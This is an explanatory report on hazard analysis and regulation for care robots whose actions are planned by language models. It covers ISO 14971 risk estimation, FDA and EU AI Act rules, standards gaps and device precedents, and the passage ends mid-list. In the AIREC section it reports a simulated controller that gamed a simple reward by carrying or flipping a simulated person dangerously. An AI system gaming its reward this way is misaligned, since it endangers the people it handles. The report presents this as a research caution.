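# Hazard analysis for care robots that plan with language models

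## Care robots with language-model planners, and how device risk is defined

A care robot assists, accompanies or monitors older people or patients in a home, a care home or a hospital. Some recent care robots use a language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, as a planner that turns a spoken request such as "bring me some water" into a series of physical actions. Analysing the hazards of such a robot means working out how it could hurt somebody, how likely and how bad the injury would be, and what would reduce the risk. Makers of medical devices already have a standard process for this, the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 14971. Much of that process also works for a robot with a language-model planner, but some parts are a poor fit.

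### From a spoken request to a moving arm

A student team's robot shows the basic design, which is fairly simple. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software the team runs on Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, for the household-robot league of the RoboCup competition. A speech-recognition model turns the user's speech into text. Cameras and object-detection software find and label the things in view. A stored map supplies the names and outlines of rooms and furniture.

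The system then gives the language model a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings, the user's command and a list of skills. A skill is a pre-built action that the planner can call, and this robot has 12. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", the model picks the skills for moving, finding an object and grasping, in that order. Conventional robot software plots a path, estimates where the gripper should close on the cup, and drives the motors.

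This planner works from a description of the room, so mistakes in the description carry over into the plan. Fumoto and colleagues mention that typing errors in a hand-made map can make the robot behave unexpectedly, which is partly why they now scan the furniture with a phone.

Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, built a robot on similar lines for care homes, with tighter limits on the model. They write the input at time *t* as

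S(t) = {I(t), C(t), M}

where I(t) is what the user has just said, C(t) is the robot's current operating mode and M is a map of named zones such as the bathroom and the nurse station. The language model takes S(t) together with a fixed set of written instructions and outputs one action. There are only five: follow the user, drive to a zone, alert staff, retrieve an item, stop. The system checks each call before acting on it. It accepts a drive command only if the destination is on the map. It blocks a call that makes no sense in context, such as setting off somewhere during an emergency, and asks the user a question instead.

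In a simulated facility, Liu and colleagues gave the robot nine spoken instructions, ten times each. It chose the right action and completed it in 84 of the 90 trials, compared with 44 for a program that matched keywords. Most of the gap came from indirect requests. The keyword program failed every time at "I'm thirsty" and "My leg hurts", while the language model got 19 of those 20 trials right. The language model's weakest result, eight out of ten, was for a resident who reports feeling dizzy and then asks for heart medicine. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to ambiguous phrasing, which led to actions that were plausible but broke the care protocol. A bystander might not notice such errors. The ten people who rated the robot in a separate user study were between 20 and 30 years old, so their approval is weak evidence of how residents would get on with it.

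Stop functions differ a lot in what they depend on. In Liu and colleagues' robot, a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) monitors the user and, if it detects signs of a fall, interrupts whatever the robot is doing and notifies the language model, which alerts staff. Both are foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, so the halt depends on one foundation model being right and the alert depends on two. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a planner that can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and that stop also depends on a model detecting the person.

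A cruder stop needs no such judgement. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports work with AIREC, a humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo. AIREC halts if a balance point calculated from its motion leaves a 12-centimetre square, or if the torque or position error in a joint passes a limit. A stop like this works however bad the plan is, but it doesn't check the plan, so it wouldn't prevent the robot from delivering the wrong tablets.

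### Talking, planning and moving

A care robot can contain a language model but no planner. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, reviewed 22 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that most systems use the model to talk. The studies' researchers typically added it to an existing robot to provide companionship, coaching or reminders. Fewer robots physically assisted people, and those that did usually worked from a narrow list of actions.

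A robot that only talks can still do harm, but only through someone who acts on what it says. Qiu and colleagues cite a companion robot for older adults whose language model gave outdated information and disrupted conversations. But they also cite a hospital robot whose usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 after upgrades that included a language model.

A planner that calls fixed skills outputs skill names from a list, plus details such as which room or which object. Engineers can write and test each skill beforehand, and the model cannot invent new arm movements. It can still pick the wrong skill, or the right one at the wrong moment or for the wrong resident.

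A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and language and outputs motor control directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the company's model of that name this way. Such a model may have no list of skills to inspect, because the network generates the movements itself.

The two designs can also be combined. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes ER 2, released in July 2026, as a planner that talks with people, plans multi-step tasks and hands movement to a separate vision-language-action model. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists text, images, video and audio as its inputs and text as its output. In a September 2025 version, the planner passed the movement model a plain-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). That instruction could be any sentence, whereas the student team's robot allows only 12 skills. But developers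 can also connect ER 2 to their own fixed functions, so an analyst can't tell which design a robot uses from the model's name and has to check what the planner can call.

### Robots in use and on trial in 2026

Most robots at work today are still single-purpose industrial machines (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026). In care, the established robots seem mostly to be ones that talk with people. According to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (June 2026), robots that chat with older people and remind them to take their medicine have become a fixed part of some care facilities.

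Mobile robots are also being tested. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (May 2026) describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the New Hampshire apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the pilot. Several times a day, the robot rolls out and prompts Brian Marquis, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. It asks for a yes or no and then plays an exercise video on its screen, an exchange too simple to require a language model.

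The Japanese care-home operator Charm Care has been testing a humanoid robot called cinnamon at one of its homes since July 2026. According to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a press release from the robot's maker, the patrol function is finished, but development is only beginning on the function that would send the robot to a resident who presses the call button. The company reports that residents responded positively, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

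None of these is a language-model planner that routinely fetches things for residents, and Liu and colleagues had not yet taken their robot into a real care home. Anyone analysing the hazards of such a product in 2026 has little more than laboratory results and small trials to work from.

AIREC's best-known task is far more physical, and no language model planned it. Miller and colleagues, from the University of Edinburgh, Waseda and other institutions, had AIREC lift a medical mannequin from a bed, carry it to a wheelchair and put it down. To their knowledge, no humanoid had done this before without human intervention. The control software learned the movements through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find actions that earn a numerical reward. Training ran in simulation on a single graphics card and reached competitive performance in about an hour.

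For a hazard analyst, the demonstration's limits matter more than its success. The team used a replica bedroom and a mannequin that was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, with its wrists and knees loosely wrapped together. On the real robot, the researchers replayed recorded movements at a third of the training rate, with no feedback to correct them. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and the safety stops on torque and joint position tripped frequently as the robot lowered the mannequin into the chair. AIREC cannot yet hold a 50 kg person, because that would take about 375 newton-metres at each shoulder and its motors are rated at 220. The researchers also say there is no guarantee that a typical neural network will avoid unsafe actions when circumstances change slightly.

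For comparison, the researchers also trained a simulated version with a simpler reward, which for transport measured only the person's distance from the wheelchair. On the longer route, it succeeded in one training run out of five. In the others, it carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, threw them overhead, or flipped them through a full circle. These dangerous movements could still earn reward because they brought the person closer to the wheelchair.

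### An invented example robot

A hazard analysis is easier to follow when it is applied to a particular machine. The example here is an invented wheeled robot with one arm that works in a nursing home. It fetches objects, hands over drinks and medicines that a nurse has already packed, answers call bells and alerts staff. Its planner is a language model that calls fixed skills, such as "go to room 12" or "pick up the cup". The robot's maker buys the model from an outside supplier, which releases new versions from time to time.

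The 1,000 example robots in service each receive 40 commands a day, for a total of 40,000 a day, or 14.6 million a year. Rachman and colleagues observe that a robot making 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99% of the time. If the example robots got 99% of their commands right, the fleet would get 400 wrong every day. Most of those mistakes would be trivial, such as bringing a blue cardigan instead of a grey one, but a few would involve hazards such as hot tea or another person's tablets.

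### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment (ISO, 2019). A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation occurs when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

When the example robot carries a cup of hot tea down the corridor, the tea is already a hazard, though nobody is in danger from it yet. If the resident who asked for it has fallen asleep and the planner calls the hand-over skill anyway, the robot holds the hot cup over the lap of someone who won't take it. This is the hazardous situation. If the tea spills and scalds the resident, the scald is the harm.

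The probability of harm therefore has two factors. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Outsourced Pharma (2021) sets out the relation as an annex to the standard illustrates it:

P = P1 × P2

Suppose the cup ends up over a sleeping resident once in 100,000 commands, and one such event in 20 ends in a scald. P is then one in two million per command, which means about seven scalds a year over 14.6 million commands. A check that the resident is awake would lower P1. Cooler tea would lower P2 and make any scald less severe.

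Outsourced Pharma also warns against the common assumption that a hazardous situation always leads to harm. Analysts tend to make this mistake when they look only at faults and failures. For a planner, looking only at faults would also miss hazards like the one in the tea example, where nothing broke and the speech recognition, motors and gripper all worked correctly.

The process itself runs in this order:

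1. Plan the work, and set the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable.
2. Analyse the risks. This means stating the intended use (what the manufacturer says the product is for) and the reasonably foreseeable misuse (what people will predictably do with it instead), then identifying hazards and hazardous situations and estimating the risk of each.
3. Evaluate each risk against the criteria.
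4. Control the risks that need it, check what risk remains after each measure, and check whether the measure has created new risks.
5. Judge the overall residual risk, meaning everything that remains, taken together.
6. Monitor the product during production and use, and act on what turns up.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so two makers of near-identical robots could both follow the standard and accept different levels of risk. The standard also allows its risk management process to be used for products that some jurisdictions do not class as medical devices, which is useful for a robot whose legal status may vary by country. The current edition dates from December 2019, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025.

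### Two properties that strain the process

The analysis in step 2 is easiest when someone can list everything the device does. This is tedious but possible for a device with a few modes and a range of settings, but nobody can list all of a language-model planner's outputs in advance. Even with a fixed set of skills, the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With 12 skills, a six-step plan can take 12⁶ forms, or nearly three million, before counting the different rooms, objects or residents each step could refer to. Most of those plans are nonsense that the model would probably never produce, but nobody can say beforehand exactly which ones it will produce, since residents can ask for anything in any words.

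The same request can also produce different results. In Liu and colleagues' trials, "Take me to exercise" worked nine times out of ten. This variation makes it hard to estimate P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs. The usual approach is to trace the sequences of events that lead to a hazardous situation and estimate how likely each one is, but here the list of sequences has no clear end.

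The planner's behaviour can also change when its model is updated. Google DeepMind's planner had three versions in about ten months: 1.5 in September 2025, 1.6 in April 2026 (Graesser and Xu, 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*), and ER 2 in July 2026. Each version may plan differently for the same request, so test results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

The change can happen without anyone touching the robot. Liu and colleagues use a cloud version of GPT-4o, and the supplier of a cloud model can alter or withdraw it while the robot's arm, wheels and skills stay the same. The researchers plan to move the computing onto local hardware, mainly to cut delays and depend less on cloud services. A local copy would also give the maker more control over when the model changes.

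ISO 14971 includes the monitoring in step 6 partly because products can change after release. But the estimates from step 2 describe the robot as it was at the time of the analysis. If the supplier of the example robot's model switched versions overnight, the 1,000 robots could together carry out 40,000 commands the next day using a planner the maker had never tested.

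## Deciding which laws and standards apply to a robot

Two identical robots can fall under different laws because their makers describe them differently. In both the United States and the European Union, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker therefore starts by writing down exactly what the robot is for, then compares that statement with each market's definition of a device. The result determines which regulator is involved, how the EU's AI Act applies and which safety standards apply.

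### From claims to a medical device

The US definition of a medical device covers machines intended to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeats that definition and explains which products the agency does not actively regulate. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition but adds monitoring a disease and compensating for an injury or disability. The inclusion of disability matters here because much of a care robot's work is doing things that a person no longer can.

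To decide whether a robot has a medical purpose, the FDA looks at its advertising, its user interface and what it does, as well as its manual. A robot whose advertisements promise to slow dementia has a medical purpose, even if the manual calls it a friendly companion.

The US also has a policy for products on the border between health and lifestyle. The FDA issued the current version on 6 January 2026, replacing the one from 2019. If a product is intended only for general wellness and presents a low risk, the FDA does not intend to check whether it is a device, or to enforce the device rules if it is.

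What is often called the exemption for general wellness products has two legal bases. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains that a statute excludes wellness software from the definition of a device, while other wellness products rely on the FDA choosing not to enforce its device requirements. A talking robot could therefore have software that is not legally a device and a body that is exempt only because of the FDA's enforcement policy.

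Some wellness claims mention no disease, such as claims to promote fitness, relaxation, sleep or mental acuity. A maker may also mention a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce its risk or help people live well with it, and the link must be generally accepted in medicine. In the FDA's examples, software that tracks sleep and exercise can claim to help people live well with anxiety, but a product that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder is outside the policy.

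The policy also covers some non-invasive sensors. A companion robot could estimate a user's pulse, show how it changes over a week and suggest that seeing a health professional might help. But it could not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give ongoing alerts meant to manage an illness.

The low-risk condition rules out products that are invasive or implanted, and technology, such as lasers, that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. None of the FDA's worked examples is a robot, so a maker would have to make its own argument that a robot arm working close to frail people is low risk. The FDA also says that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe.

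A product can fail the wellness test and still not be a device. If a robot has no medical function and its maker makes no health claims, the robot does not meet the definition of a device and does not need the exemption.

### Classifying four care robots

The table applies these definitions to four robots, each with a typical claim.

| Robot | Typical claim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
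| Companion that chats | "Conversation and company" | Not a device | Not a device |
| Robot that fetches objects | "Brings everyday items" | Not a device | Not a device |
| Robot that hands over medicines | "Gives residents their prescribed medicines" | Probably a device | Probably a device |
| Robot that lifts patients | "Moves patients from bed to chair" | Device | Device |

A companion robot that only keeps people company has no medical purpose. If the maker also claims that the robot helps people relax, the maker can use the US wellness policy, and the preamble to the EU regulation likewise excludes well-being software from the definition of a medical device. Claiming that the same robot treats depression would make it a medical device in both markets.

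Bringing someone a cardigan is a household service, even in a nursing home. A robot that does this is harder to classify if its maker sells it as a replacement for lost arm function. That claim comes close to the EU's wording on compensating for disability, and the FDA's wellness policy does not cover claims to restore a function impaired by disease. If a fetching robot for the home is not a medical device, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission may have authority over it.

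**The medicine robot** is the hardest of the four to classify. A cart that takes a sealed box from the pharmacy to the nurses' station is making a delivery, but a robot that finds the right resident, hands over that resident's tablets and records the handover is carrying out part of the treatment. US rules already put a similar device, the remote medication management system, in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. That device stores prescribed medicines, alerts the patient when a dose is due and releases it. The wellness policy does not apply here, because managing prescribed medicines is not a lifestyle activity.

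A robot that lifts patients fits the EU definition of a medical device directly, because moving someone who cannot move unaided compensates for a disability. US rules list patient lifts by name, with mains-powered lifts in Class II and battery-powered ones in Class I, but those entries describe hoists with slings. A humanoid that works out its own movements, as AIREC did with its mannequin, may be too different from a hoist to share its classification.

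Because the example robot hands over medicines, its maker should assume that it is a device in both markets. Deleting the medicine claim from the brochure would not change this if the robot still had a skill for handing over tablets.

In the US, medical device makers have to register, list their products, follow quality-management rules and report certain incidents. Many also need FDA clearance before they can sell their products. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in 2026, but it does not change these duties.

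In the EU, the next step is to find the device's risk class: I, IIa, IIb or III. Makers of most Class I devices assess their own products, while higher classes need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is in Class IIa or higher. This rule could cover a planner that helps decide who gets which medicine, so the example robot's maker should plan for an outside assessment.

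### The AI Act after the 2026 omnibus

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI is either a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product. Second, that product needs a third-party assessment before sale.

In 2026 the EU changed the timetable for high-risk duties and the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the changes on 16 June, and they took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the omnibus law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), high-risk duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028.

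A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance is not a safety component. This exclusion does not apply where a failure would endanger health and safety, so it might not cover a fetching robot's planner.

The example planner can make the robot hold hot tea over a sleeping resident, so it probably counts. The maker would find it hard to argue that a wrong plan isn't a malfunction because every part worked, when its own risk analysis lists the scald as a harm the planner can cause.

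The condition on third-party assessment can give odd results. EU guidance puts ordinary patient hoists in Class I, where makers usually assess their own products. If a lifting robot stayed in that class, its AI might not count as high-risk under the medical device route, even though the robot could drop someone. The AI in a Class IIa medicine robot would count as high-risk.

The AI Act will apply directly to high-risk medical devices. Makers will have duties on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They can build the AI risk assessment into their existing risk process, so the example robot's maker can keep a single ISO 14971 file.

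Some duties under the AI Act may shrink before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and the Act's requirements can be limited. The law provides for doing this through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, though the Council of the EU's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls them implementing acts.

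The maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its language model supplier on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose AI models, even open-source ones. The omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. For the example robot, the agreement could cover what the supplier must disclose before changing the model.

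A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a robot model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A robot whose planner gets a new language model every few months may soon lose this exemption, though the omnibus has no rule on whether a new language model version counts as a significant change. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect robots sold to public nursing homes.

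A companion robot may fall outside the Act's high-risk duties but still have to meet its transparency rules. Its maker must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Makers of systems that generate speech or text must also mark the output as artificial. Makers of products already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

How the AI Act applies to medical devices could still change. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, Parliament wanted to take every product law out of the group to which the Act applies directly, but the final text moved only machinery. The Commission's separate proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation, from December 2025, would move medical devices out as well. A maker should plan for the Act to apply directly unless that revision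 becomes law.

### Robots under machinery law

A moving robot that is not a medical device normally falls under EU machinery law. If the robot is a medical device, the Medical Device Regulation also requires it to meet the machinery safety requirements wherever they are more specific than the regulation's own.

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which makers can choose between them, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Robots placed on the market before then must meet the Directive. Some older documents give the date as 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed. A single declaration of conformity can cite both laws if the product meets both, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers.

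Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to machinery makers, but they will still face AI requirements. The European Union has told the Commission to add health and safety rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. These rules are to apply by 2 August 2028. They need not reflect the AI Act's article on written agreements with model suppliers, so a maker of fetching robots may have to negotiate for information that a medical device maker could demand by law.

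According to the European Parliament's summary, the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". These components are one of six categories of machinery that need such assessment. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* says the high-risk list also covers machines with such a safety system built in.

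The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. On a broad reading, it also covers models that learned during training and then stayed fixed, which is how most machine learning in products works. Intertek warns that the term may apply much more widely than engineers expect. The example planner would be hard to classify even on the narrow reading, because it does not learn during use but its supplier replaces it from time to time.

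This gives makers a practical reason to keep machine learning out of the robot's safety functions. The outside-assessment rule could apply to the learned fall detector in Liu and colleagues' robot, but not to AIREC's stop, which uses fixed limits. A maker that relies on fixed limits avoids the argument over "self-evolving" but must still show that the limits protect people.

According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the Commission has released only draft chapters of its guide to the regulation, and they may change before the full version comes out.

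### The gap between robot and medical standards

Laws set general requirements, and standards give makers detailed ways to meet them. The obvious standard for a care robot is ISO 13482. Its current edition, ISO (2014), covers personal care robots but excludes robots that are medical devices. The standard therefore no longer covers the example robot once its maker adds prescribed medicines to its intended use, although its wheels and arm are no less dangerous than before.

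The revision will not close this gap. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition was still current. According to the catalogue, the new edition is not intended for medical applications. It is unclear whether this excludes a hospital robot that carries linen, which works in a medical setting but is not a medical device.

An earlier draft, ISO (2024), shows what a care-robot maker would lose. It covers collisions, physical contact with people, instability while carrying loads, and navigation. It also has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, which is closest to what the planner does. For each hazard, it puts safer design first, then safeguards and user information, and includes a heading for checking the result.

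The draft is weaker on lifting people. ISO removed the old clauses on robots that carry a person and states that the draft has no requirements for transporting people. ISO also tells makers to consider whether the figures in some supporting standards, including one on how fast people approach a machine, suit older people.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, raises a broader objection in *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026). Lee argues that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but does not set limits or propose test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. If Lee is right, even the maker of a non-medical robot that fetches things will have to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

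The draft also applies to robots with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. The example robot's maker could argue that fetching cardigans qualifies, but the exclusion for medical devices makes that uncertain. Either way, the maker can use the hazard list but should not claim that the whole robot conforms to the standard.

Among the medical standards, IEC 60601-1 covers the basic safety and essential performance of medical electrical equipment, and the related IEC 80601-2-78 covers robots that help with rehabilitation or compensate for impaired movement. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. None of these standards was written for a language model that chooses the robot's next action.

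### A machine-learning guide that leaves out language models

ISO 14971 applies to a medical device whatever software it contains. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to medical devices with machine learning (ISO, 2026). The guide does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it excludes the example robot's planner.

NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, calls the exclusion self-contradictory on a strict reading. The final draft, ISO (2026), defines machine learning as a function that can learn from input data instead of strictly following specific instructions. Language models fit that definition, and the draft's introduction mentions generative AI as a kind of deep learning.

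"Self-contradictory" seems too strong, because a document can define a broad category and then cover only part of it. NSF's point about mixed systems is more serious. Some devices use a language model only to choose from a short list of answers, so the model works much like an ordinary classifier. NSF says the makers of these devices will have to decide for themselves where the boundary lies and justify that decision in their risk files.

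A planner limited to fixed skills is one of these borderline systems. Liu and colleagues' model chooses one of five actions, so its maker could test it much like a classifier. The example planner is less like a classifier because it combines skills into sequences and accepts requests in any wording. Read literally, the exclusion covers both planners because both use a large language model.

The guide's narrow scope is defensible. NSF notes that the guide assumes models with a limited range of outputs, known right answers and testable acceptance criteria. A scan classifier usually has all of these. But a request like "Help me get comfortable" has no single right answer, so extending the guide to language models would have required more than a change to its stated scope.

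Timing also played a part. The guide grew out of a 2023 US report. Pat Baird of Philips, who worked on both documents, told Schmitt (2024), in *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage*, that generative AI "really wasn't around so much" when the group wrote the earlier report, and that they were still debating whether to add it. A narrow guide in 2026 was probably more useful than a complete one years later, but it leaves makers of language-model devices without equivalent advice.

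They can still borrow from it. According to NSF, its most practical part is a 15-row table that links hazards to sequences of events, hazardous situations, harms and possible controls. Its subjects include data quality, bias, overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and overtrust. The material on overtrust applies almost unchanged to the example robot, because a nurse who has seen hundreds of correct deliveries may stop checking the name on the packet. The rows on data quality are harder to use, because the robot's maker probably cannot inspect the data its supplier used to train the model.

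The guide also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support at Level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at Level 5. The final draft's introduction separates generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. This distinction is useful for describing a planner because a maker can ask which steps a person checks. In the example robot, the planner does all three for an ordinary request. Requiring a nurse to approve each medicine delivery would give the selection step to a person without changing how the robot fetches a cardigan.

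In the final draft, ISO tells makers to set the criteria for an acceptable model at the start, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. This advice suits language models particularly well. If the example planner got 97% of test requests right, its maker might be tempted to make 97% the target afterwards.

The clause on monitoring after release distinguishes between improvements to the concept, retraining and continuous learning. NSF says makers should now define in advance what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version, how often to check for declining performance and how to track versions. These plans work best when the maker controls the model. The example robot's maker can check performance every week but can return to last month's model only if the supplier still offers it.

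## Regulatory precedents and proposals for generative AI devices

Medical devices usually reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, the predicate. Most AI-enabled devices reached the market this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker with no suitable predicate can ask the FDA to classify a new type of device through the De Novo route.

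The example robot's maker would struggle to find a predicate for the planner. It could cite machines that move or dose patients under software control, a diabetes app whose developer says it contains a language model, and an FDA discussion paper on generative AI. Each would support part of the argument, but none is a clear precedent for the planner's main job, which is deciding what a robot should do next.

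### Machines that already act on patients

Automated insulin pumps work with little supervision. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes, though the wearer still has to enter meals. The evidence included a three-month trial in which 123 people with type 1 diabetes used the pump and had no severe episodes of low blood sugar. A trial can test such a pump fairly thoroughly because the pump controls one drug to keep one measurement within a target range, but a robot that answers any spoken request has no equivalent measurement.

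Surgical robots mostly leave the decisions to a surgeon. The da Vinci system copies the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Its software scales and steadies the movements but does not choose where to cut. The system was cleared in 2000 on evidence that included a comparison with conventional keyhole surgery.

The ReWalk exoskeleton, a rehabilitation robot that the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2014, is closer in form to the example robot. It is a set of motorised leg braces for people with spinal cord injuries. The wearer selects stand, sit or walk on a wrist remote, and a trained companion assists. This short menu resembles the example robot's fixed skills, except that a language model selects among those skills. The FDA reviewed tests of ReWalk's hardware, software and batteries, plus clinical data from 30 people.

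Dosing software is the closest precedent for robots that handle medicines. Hygieia's d-Nav System calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, starting from a clinician's prescription, and the patient follows the recommendation. According to a comparison that the FDA (2025) published with a later clearance, d-Nav can usually change a dose by at most 20%. It can lower the dose daily but raise it no more than once a week. The limits on increases are probably stricter because too much insulin is more immediately dangerous than too little. A robot maker could apply the same idea by letting the planner call a nurse at any time but requiring several checks before it can use the hand-over skill.

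### A diabetes app that talks

That later clearance was for UpDoc, a phone app that also helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its predicate was d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as K253281, a drug dose calculator found substantially equivalent on 23 December 2025.

A clinician sets the patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. A cloud program calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings and, by default, limits any change to 20%. If the patient reports a symptom not listed in the plan, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

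*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes a device that holds conversations but follows a fixed clinical protocol. The language model handles only the conversation. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, likewise describes the dosing logic as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

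UpDoc's developer did no clinical testing. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the evidence the agency accepted: software documentation, cybersecurity information, and human factors studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the developer may make without a new submission. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic. The plan covers new insulins, added languages, and other data sources, but has no category for replacing a language model.

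The company says UpDoc is the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. It announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Neither the clearance summary nor the decision summary contains the terms "language model" or "artificial intelligence".

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the outlet that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. The article quotes UpDoc's chief executive on the FDA's plans but does not mention the clearance.

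The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device. Formally, the FDA cleared a dose calculator that accepts speech and chat. If a language model only collects the data and passes on the instructions, the agency may not count the product as a generative AI device. The spokesperson may also have overlooked UpDoc. The public documents do not show which explanation is right, so a maker should not cite UpDoc as proof that the FDA has examined a language model and found it safe.

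UpDoc is more useful as a design to copy. In the example robot, the language model could turn "I think I'm due my tablets" into a structured request, and an ordinary program holding the nurse's schedule could decide whether to release the packet. That would work for medicines, but nobody has written a protocol for requests like "Help me get comfortable".

The lock is also harder to apply to a care robot than to an app. Locking an app doesn't create a physical hazard, but a robot that locks while holding hot tea over someone's lap is still a danger to them.

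Two other FDA programmes include generative AI, though neither grants clearance. According to MedTech Dive, the agency has given a handful of tools, including one that drafts radiology reports, "breakthrough designation", which is meant to speed up development and review. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

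### From the advisory meetings to a discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting, on generative AI, in November 2024. Panel members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems should be accountable for these devices, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Afterwards the trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices.

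On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. On its web page for the paper, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose policy changes and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A maker can use the paper to prepare questions for the FDA but cannot claim to comply with it.

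### Placing the example robot on two axes

The FDA's proposed risk framework has two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples for each. The first axis is how independently a function acts, and it has four levels:

1. Non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. Action-directing information, such as telling someone to seek emergency care.
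3. Action under a clinician's supervision.
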